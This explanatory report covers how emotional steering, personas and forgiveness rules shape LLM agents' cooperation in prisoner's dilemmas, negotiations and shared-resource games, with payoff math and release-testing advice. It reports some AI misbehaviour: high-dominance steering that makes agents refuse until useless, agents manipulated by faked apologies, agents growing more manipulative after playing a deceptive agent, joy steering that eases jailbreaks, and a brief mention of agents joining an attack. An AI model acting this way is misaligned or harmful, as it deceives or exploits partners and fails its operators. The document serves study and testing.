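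The researchers built an agent that plans, checks its plans and carries them out, and measured how often it completed research and question-answering tasks. It did best at moderate emotional settings. Compared with the neutral state, success was 28 percent higher with slightly raised dominance, 17 percent higher with slightly raised arousal and 16 percent higher with slightly *lowered* valence. These are relative gains for the best setting on the tasks used to find it, so gains on new tasks are likely to be smaller.

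The side effects make it hard to pick one good setting. Slightly negative valence reduced unsafe answers by 53 percent and produced more workable plans. But on reasoning problems, models with negative valence reached a usable answer less often, and agents with low valence were quicker to discard plans they had made. High dominance reduced unsafe answers by 68 percent, partly by making the model reply that it could not answer, so an agent in that state would be hard to exploit but useless as a partner.

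Random features had much less effect here than in the experiments on small models. When Sun and colleagues steered with randomly chosen features on a logic test, performance varied 71 percent less than with emotional features. The two results may be compatible, because a random disturbance can change many individual decisions in both directions while barely changing the average.

None of these tasks involved another agent with different interests, so E-STEER's results can't show which settings favour cooperation. They are still a reason to check the agent's ordinary work whenever its emotional setting changes. For example, making an agent that places orders gloomier so that it trusts less easily might also make it abandon good plans.

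### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Emotional directions may already be active in a model that nobody has steered. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) examines why Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes appears to react emotionally. The researchers found internal representations of emotion concepts and explored what these imply for behaviour that matters to alignment.

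In a summary of the work, Anthropic suggests that such representations could arise because training pushes a model to act like a character with human traits, and because models also develop general representations of abstract concepts that underlie their actions. A model could therefore naturally develop machinery that imitates parts of human psychology. This claim is about what the representations do and leaves open whether the model feels anything.

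If this is right, an agent without an emotional setting may not start from a neutral state. A long dispute with a supplier could activate the same kind of representation that a steering experiment activates on purpose. Testers would then need to look at emotional reactions in ordinary negotiations as well as in agents told to be angry.

### When the partner shows an emotion

In the twenty-round prisoner's dilemmas of de Melo and colleagues, the models had no assigned emotion but saw a picture of their partner's face after each round. No caption explained the expression. The meaning of a smile depended on what had just happened:

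| What happened | Cooperative faces | Competitive faces |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Joy | Regret |
| Only the partner defected | Regret | Joy |
| Only the model defected | Anger | Anger |
| Both defected | Neutral | Neutral |

A third set of partners kept a neutral face throughout. A partner's strategy did not depend on its expressions, so an extortionate partner could look sorry every time it took advantage of the model.

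The older models and people who had played the same game together averaged 54.6 percent cooperation with partners that showed cooperative faces and 43.6 percent with partners that showed competitive ones. Most of the models' sensitivity came from Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a standard effect-size scale from 0 to 1, the effect of emotion was 0.114 for Gemini, 0.030 for GPT-4o and 0.012 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was close to the 0.015 for people.

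In the newer reasoning models, faces had no significant overall effect on cooperation. Only Gemini 3 Flash still showed a measurable response, with an effect size of 0.039. However, the newer models could clearly interpret the faces, because expressions still changed their predictions of what the partner would do next. Before the last round with generous partners of good reputation, GPT-5.2 predicted cooperation with an average probability of 0.88 after cooperative faces and 0.48 after competitive ones, but it then defected against all of these partners, as described earlier.

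De Melo and colleagues suggest that newer models rely on emotion when better evidence is missing or contradictory, for example when a partner with a bad reputation behaves generously. The clearest support comes from Gemini 3 Flash's last rounds with generous partners.

| Partner's reputation | Cooperative faces | Neutral faces | Competitive faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperated in 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
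| Unknown | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Competitive | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Faces made little difference when a partner's reputation was good but a large difference when it was unknown, though each figure comes from only ten games with one model. There is weaker evidence from GPT-5.2, which became less forgiving in style with generous partners of unknown reputation when they showed competitive faces. The newer models generally ignored a partner's face when it was the only signal that disagreed with the others. The suggestion is reasonable, but it rests on a few cases.

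In the same experiment with six open-weight models, emotion had a significant effect only on Gemma 4. Some of the others may have been bad at reading faces, so the lack of a significant effect is not evidence of good judgement.

### Whether an agent should react as people do

Whether emotion should affect an agent's decisions depends on the agent's job. A researcher who uses agents to simulate an economics experiment wants human reactions, including foolish ones. A firm does not want its ordering agent to build a reserve because the prompt mentioned that a dog had just barked at the agent, which is one of the ways Mozikov and colleagues induced fear.

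Whether an emotion should change how much an agent cooperates depends more on its cause than on the emotion itself. It is sensible to cooperate less with a co-player that has plagiarised the agent's ideas, because it may well cheat again, but plagiarism by another colleague is no evidence about the co-player. A tester can separate these cases by comparing how often the agent cooperates with no emotion, with anger at a third party and with anger at the co-player. Suppose the rates are 70, 55 and 40 percent. The drop from 70 to 55 is then an effect of mood, which the firm should want to remove. The further drop to 40 is a response to evidence about the co-player, and removing it would make the agent easier to exploit.

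Anger can help a responder, because one with a reputation for rejecting unfair offers tends to receive better ones, even though each rejection leaves it with nothing. But this works only if the responder accepts good offers. When angry, GPT-3.5 rejected everything, so a proposer would have had no reason to be generous to it. GPT-4 was closer to what a firm might want, since it accepted every offer above half the sum in all emotional states and became stricter about low offers when angry.

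Even so, a rule would probably work better than an emotional setting. A firm can tell its agent to reject any split below 40 percent, or to answer each unprovoked reserve with one of its own. The partner then faces the same deterrent, and the agent has no mood that could affect how it treats everyone else. An emotional setting might still help in situations no rule covers, but none of these studies tested that.

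### Manipulation by displayed emotion

An agent can resist emotional displays and still take them into account. Regret after a defection can be useful evidence that the partner made a mistake. But an agent can display regret without giving anything up, whether or not it intends to change. The framework in the earlier paper by Mozikov and colleagues even includes a prompt that has a model choose which emotion to show its opponent.

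In one of de Melo and colleagues' games, Gemini 2.0 Flash faced an extortionate partner that had a good reputation and showed cooperative facial expressions. Gemini decided to cooperate again, citing the partner's "likely regret from the last round". Claude Sonnet 4.6 met the same kind of partner and wrote that the partner's expression "suggests genuine remorse", but it defected and offered to resume cooperation if the partner cooperated first.

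An agent that believes every apology can be exploited. As shown earlier, under the usual payoffs, a constant defector earns 1 + 4*f* points a round against an agent that always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability *f*. A constant cooperator earns 3. If the agent forgives 20 percent of defections, a defector earns 1.8 points and would do better to cooperate. If displays of regret raise forgiveness to 80 percent, a partner that defects and looks sorry every time earns 4.2, which makes defecting its best strategy.

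An agent can protect itself by accepting an apology only when the partner gives something up. In the ordering example, a firm that claims it built a reserve by mistake could hand over half of it. The agent could also forgive at most one defection a year, which would limit what a dishonest partner can gain.

A tester can check for this weakness by keeping a partner's moves fixed and changing only what it expresses, as de Melo and colleagues did. The difference in how often the agent cooperates after a defection measures how much an apology increases cooperation. Purchasing agents mostly exchange text, so the test should use written apologies, pleas and threats as well as faces. It should also vary anger separately. In the experiment with faces, cooperative and competitive partners showed anger at the same moment, so comparing them can't show whether anger works as a threat.

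A partner might also try to change the agent's own state. In some of the games in the earlier paper, the model had to name its emotion after every round, and the answer was added to its history. In one, GPT-3.5 started out angry at a partner that chose its own favourite concert every time. The model reported anger after all ten rounds and gave in only twice. It earned 14 dollars, while giving in every time would have earned it 70. The anger may not have caused this, since models without an emotion often gave in just as rarely. But a hostile partner could exploit a record that repeats "you felt angry", and a firm that doesn't need these reports can leave them out.

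## Choosing settings for an application and keeping the group stable

A firm may use one agent to order parts from a supplier that competitors also use, another to haggle with strangers, and a team of agents to maintain its software. By default, they all have whatever personality the developer gave the model. The firm could instead choose a personality and an emotional setting for each job, so that each group stays cooperative without becoming easy to exploit.

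Experiments support parts of this proposal. Instructions, training and steering can all change how often a model cooperates, forgives and retaliates, although some models hardly respond. There is also good evidence that no single strategy suits every situation. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 programs in 45,600 tournaments that differed in their entrants, match lengths and error rates. No program did well in all of them. The successful ones retaliated readily when matches were short, were more generous when moves sometimes went wrong, and cooperated about as often as the other entrants.

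Those were fixed programs, not language models. The rest of the proposal is still only an argument that a firm can work out good settings before release and that the resulting group will stay cooperative. Apparently nobody has compared groups whose settings suit the job with groups that share one default.

### Measuring stability

A stable group returns to its earlier level of cooperation after a disturbance. To measure recovery from an error, a tester can secretly change one agent's move from cooperation to defection and count the rounds until the group cooperates as much as before. Some groups may never recover, so the tester should also report the share that don't.

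To measure resistance, the tester replaces one agent with a defector and reports how much the other agents still cooperate with one another and whether the defector earns more than it would have by cooperating. Testing both a constant defector and an occasional one is useful, since agents that stop cooperating with the first may tolerate the second.

Variation between runs matters because a high average can include runs in which cooperation collapsed. A group that cooperates fully in nine runs and not at all in the tenth averages 90 percent, the same as a group that cooperates in 90 percent of rounds in every run. A firm that depends on the group every month would much prefer the second group.

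These measures mean little without the level of cooperation, because a group of constant defectors also returns quickly to its earlier behaviour. The level also needs breaking down by agent. *NetworkGames* (2025) paired agents of 16 personality types. They cooperated 49 percent of the time on average, but some types kept cooperating while others exploited them.

### How much to forgive

Suppose two tit-for-tat agents play a very long game with the usual payoffs, and each move has a 1 percent chance of coming out wrong. As shown earlier, the first error starts a cycle of retaliation that averages 2.5 points a round. Only another error can end this. It is equally likely to restore cooperation or to start constant defection, at 1 point a round, and from there the next error starts the alternation again. In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its rounds cooperating, half alternating and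 a quarter defecting:

(¼ × 3) + (½ × 2.5) + (¼ × 1) = 2.25

Two agents that chose their moves by coin toss would do equally well. A lower error rate delays the decline, but the final level is the same. At an error rate of 1 percent, the first error comes after about fifty rounds on average, so a ten-round test would usually end before the problem appeared.

Generous tit-for-tat repairs errors by cooperating after some of its partner's defections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the probability of forgiving as

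min(1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*))

where *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* are the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is the smaller of 1/3 and 1/2, so the agent forgives a third of defections. (The encyclopedia's main article says 25 percent for these payoffs, which doesn't match its own formula.) After an error, two such agents have a one-in-three chance of returning to cooperation each round, so the trouble lasts about three rounds, including the error itself.

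The limit of one half keeps a partner from benefiting by always defecting, as shown earlier. The limit of one third keeps it from benefiting by defecting once and then cooperating again. The partner gains 2 points by defecting, then loses 3 in the next round unless the agent forgives it. If the agent forgives more than a third of defections, the expected loss is less than 2 points, so the partner gains on average.

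The table shows average points per round. The column for two copies assumes a 1 percent error rate, and the last two columns assume no errors.

| Defections forgiven | Each of two copies | Constant defector against the agent | Partner that defects every other round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 10% | 2.91 | 1.40 | 2.65 |
| 33% | 2.97 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.25 |
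| 80% | 2.99 | 4.20 | 3.70 |

A partner that always cooperates earns 3 points. Forgiving just 10 percent of defections brings most of the benefit of forgiveness at little risk. Raising the rate from a third to 80 percent adds about 0.02 points a round when an agent plays a copy of itself, but makes defection very profitable for other partners.

An agent can also forgive by a fixed rule instead of at random. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after its partner defects twice in a row. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes it as more forgiving than tit-for-tat but still resistant to exploitation. It does resist a constant defector, but a partner that defects every other round never triggers retaliation and averages 4 points per round.

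*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studied a rule that punishes a defection once and then offers cooperation again, whatever the partner has done since. Players moved in turn, as two firms exchanging offers might. When both players used the rule, they took three rounds to recover from a mistake. With a 5 percent error rate, and help that gave the receiver three times what the giver lost, each earned about 175 points over 100 rounds, compared with 105 for each of two tit-for-tat players. A player that always defected earned 148 points against a forgiving player, less than it would have earned by using the forgiving rule itself. The forgiving player lost 36 points in that pairing.

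When Zagorsky and colleagues simulated selection, this rule came to dominate in 77 percent of runs. The figure fell to 33 percent when help was worth only twice what the helper gave up, so forgiveness depends on large gains from cooperation. It also depends on errors being fairly rare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as the error rate approaches one half, tit-for-tat becomes indistinguishable from random play, to which the best reply is to defect.

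### Starting points for three uses

The table gives settings that follow from the payoffs in three common situations. They are starting points for testing, since no experiment has confirmed them.

| Use | Reciprocation | Forgiveness | Response to displayed emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team with one owner | Near 100% | Near 100%, but report the fault | None, except to report a possible fault |
| Negotiator facing strangers | Near 100% | From 0 to 33%, lower in short dealings | Only when the partner backs it with something of value |
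| Agents sharing a resource | Near 100% | Near 100% in what the agent takes | None |

### A team with one owner

Suppose both agents in the prisoner's dilemma work for one firm, which keeps all the points. If one agent cooperates, the other raises the firm's total from 5 to 6 by cooperating too. If one defects, the other raises the total from 2 to 5 by cooperating. Retaliation therefore always lowers the firm's total, so an agent whose teammate stops helping should keep cooperating. It should also tell the owner, because the teammate may have broken down or an outsider may have taken control of it.

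Making such a team friendlier than the default may achieve little. Keluskar and colleagues gave every agent on a team the same personality and tested the teams on coding and research tasks. High agreeableness did not significantly change the results. Low agreeableness, in hostile wording, significantly hurt coding in only one of four models, but it cut GPT-4o's research score from 10.5 milestones to 3.5. The researchers suggest that coding suffered less because a program must meet formal requirements regardless of how the agents talk to each other.

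A firm might still want one critic to stop the team from agreeing too quickly, but results from Keluskar and colleagues give little reason to include one. They made a single agent disagreeable and tested three models on two kinds of task, with the critic in three different positions. The average score was below the normal team's in all 18 cases, though some of the gaps were tiny. They still recommend making the lead agent the critic, and say such a team can match or slightly outperform a normal one.

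Other evidence suggests that personalities matter little when agents share a goal. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) found no sign that particular personas, or a more diverse mix of them, changed how well groups performed. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025) reports much the same for agents that categorise text together.

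Rivalry with another team might make teammates more cooperative. Tonini and Galke (2025) tested this in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, using six copies of a small model that played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The copies played as individuals, in two teams of three that played only against their rivals, or in two teams of three whose members played both rivals and teammates. The table shows cooperation rates over five tournaments of each kind.

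| Model | No teams | Teams, rivals only | Teams, rivals and teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

For Qwen3 and Phi-4, the higher rates in the last column came mainly from matches between teammates. Cogito didn't follow this pattern and scored worst on questions about the game.

Rivalry may not have caused the increase, because Tonini and Galke also changed the agents' goal. Agents without teams had to maximise their own score, while those in the last column had to maximise both their own score and their team's. Cooperating with a teammate always raises the team's total, so the new goal could explain the increase alone. A test with team scores but no rival team would settle this. Rivalry may also make agents treat outsiders worse, as Phi-4's 13 percent suggests.

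Before release, the firm should silence one agent, corrupt another's messages, and check that the rest keep sharing and report the faults. It should also ask the team to do something that would harm an outsider and check that the agents refuse. Agents that never refuse a teammate could join an attack, as OpenAI agents did in July 2026.

### A negotiator facing strangers

How much a negotiator can forgive depends on how long its dealings are likely to last. The limit of one third assumes that another round always follows. If it follows only with probability *p*, a partner that defects once still gains 2 points, but its expected loss shrinks to 3*p*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the agent's forgiveness rate. The most the agent can safely forgive is then

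*f* = 1 − 2/(3*p*)

This is about 26 percent when *p* is 90 percent, 17 percent when *p* is 80 percent, and zero when *p* is two thirds. If dealings were shorter still, even guaranteed retaliation in the next round would not deter a single defection, and the firm would need a contract or payment in advance. The formula agrees with Glynatsi and colleagues' finding that successful programs retaliate readily in short matches.

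A hostile personality does not necessarily make an agent a firm negotiator. In the bargaining tests of Keluskar and colleagues, the hostile version of GPT-4o moved away from its opening price in 90 percent of negotiations but almost never closed a deal, so most of its concessions gained it nothing.

Simulations in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* give some support to the earlier advice to accept only apologies that cost the partner something. Forgiveness could survive selection if apologies were sincere, which depended on how much it cost to apologise.

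Interacting with badly behaved agents may also change the negotiator itself. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026), three agents played five-round social dilemmas and talked before each decision. In mixed groups, one agent had an ordinary prompt, one was prompted to value other players' well-being, and one had permission to lie and deceive. The ordinary agent answered yes-or-no questions about its character before and after the game. The table shows how its trait scores changed, in percentage points.

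| Model and trait | Three ordinary agents | Mixed group | Prompt repeated | Prompt repeated, with trait reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, agreeableness | −17 | −32 | −46 | −6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, manipulativeness | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, agreeableness | −9 | −15 | −29 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, manipulativeness | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |

The other two models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5 72B, did not become clearly more antisocial in either kind of group, so the risk depends on the model.

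The last two columns show the results when the researchers repeated the agent's prompt before every response. This increased the change in Llama and DeepSeek, perhaps because the prompt began by calling the agent "a competitive game player". Reminders of traits the model had shown before the game, such as a belief in treating people kindly, prevented most of the change. But the reminders came from the same set of statements as the questions, so the model may partly have been agreeing with what it had just read. The questionnaire also doesn't measure whether the agent defected more often.

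Tests of a negotiating agent before release should include a long encounter with a hostile partner and then one with a cooperative partner, to see whether the agent still treats the second partner fairly. The other partners should include one that defects once, one that defects every other round and one that apologises after each defection. The tester should record prices as well as the number of deals.

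### Agents sharing a limited resource

Agents can ruin a shared resource without hostility. Willis and colleagues mention small code-hosting websites that went down because crawlers competing for AI training data overloaded them.

Their shared-resource game shows why retaliation is dangerous in this setting. Each round, a cooperator takes half of its equal share of the stock and a defector takes all of its share. If the remaining stock is a fraction *x* of the maximum, it grows to *x*(3 − 2*x*), up to the maximum. When all four agents cooperate, half of the stock remains and grows back completely. With one constant defector, the stock settles at about 44 percent of the maximum. With two, the stock shrinks by at least a quarter every round. In a group of any size, the resource lasts only if more than two thirds of the agents cooperate.

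If the three cooperators respond to a lone defector by defecting too, all four take everything in the next round and the resource never recovers. An agent should therefore keep to its modest share even after others have taken too much. Others can then exploit it, so someone has to deter defectors by other means, such as fines or limits on access. Once a third of the agents are defecting, the rest can only delay the collapse by holding back, and the agent should warn its owner.

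The agent should respond to the state of the stock rather than to other agents' alarm about it. An emotional setting such as fear would be a poor choice because it usually increased defection in the experiments described earlier. If agents rushed to take more before the stock ran out, they would also cause the shortage they feared.

Agents told to favour the group can still take different amounts, depending on the model. Willis and colleagues tested the strategies that models wrote under this instruction against every possible sequence of other players' moves in a short four-player game. When the game involved a shared resource, GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies cooperated 67 percent of the time on average, Claude Haiku 4.5's 51 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's 33 percent. A firm would have to adjust the wording of the instruction for each model.

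More cooperation isn't always better, either. In another of their games, the group avoids a disaster if half its members contribute, and further contributions are wasted. Groups did best when only about half the strategies favoured the group.

When agents need to do different things, such as using a service at different times, assigning them varied personalities may not help, and a timetable would be simpler. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gave models 50 personas based on real people. The personas did not improve results in games that rewarded players for choosing differently, and they hurt results in games that rewarded matching choices.

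The release tests should use as many agents as the application will, because a setting that works in a group of four can fail in a group of 64. Testers can raise the share of selfish agents step by step until the resource collapses, repeat each mix many times and report the worst runs as well as the average. If the model writes its strategy as code, as in the experiments of Willis and colleagues, the firm can review the code and decide whether to reject it before any agent uses it.

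### Objections

A setting may produce a different level of cooperation after a model update. Cooperation changes between versions even when no personality is assigned, and Leon and colleagues found that the effect of a persona depends on the model. It is therefore best to treat each setting as specific to one model version and to repeat the stability tests with every new version. The tests should also mix old and new versions, since firms won't all update at the same time. A strategy written as code would stay the same after an update, though it would cover only the decisions its author foresaw.

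Settings can also affect honesty and safety in ways that are hard to predict. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that a small Llama model steered towards joy was easier to talk into answering forbidden requests. Steering it towards an emotion also made it less likely to correct false claims in a question. Greater agreeableness made it agree more with stereotypes. Anger made its language more toxic but made it slightly better at protecting private information. The researchers advise using low intensities and retesting safety after every change. Those tests cost money, so a setting that adds only a little cooperation may not be worth using.

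An operator could use the same controls to make an agent exploit others. This objection is strong because Chang and colleagues needed only a few sentences to create a malicious persona. Keluskar and colleagues conclude that personality prompts are mainly a way to induce adversarial behaviour, since models are already trained to be cooperative. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recommend recording the settings and telling users about them, but a dishonest operator would do neither. Other firms therefore have to protect themselves by testing how their own agents respond to a defector, without relying on what a partner says about its settings.

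Where someone can enforce a rule, a firm should usually start with the rule before adjusting settings. Contracts and mediators made cooperation worthwhile even for models that pursued only their own points, and Willis and colleagues found that selfish settings spread in large groups without such support. Settings would still matter for whatever a contract can't easily cover, such as the shortage warnings discussed earlier.
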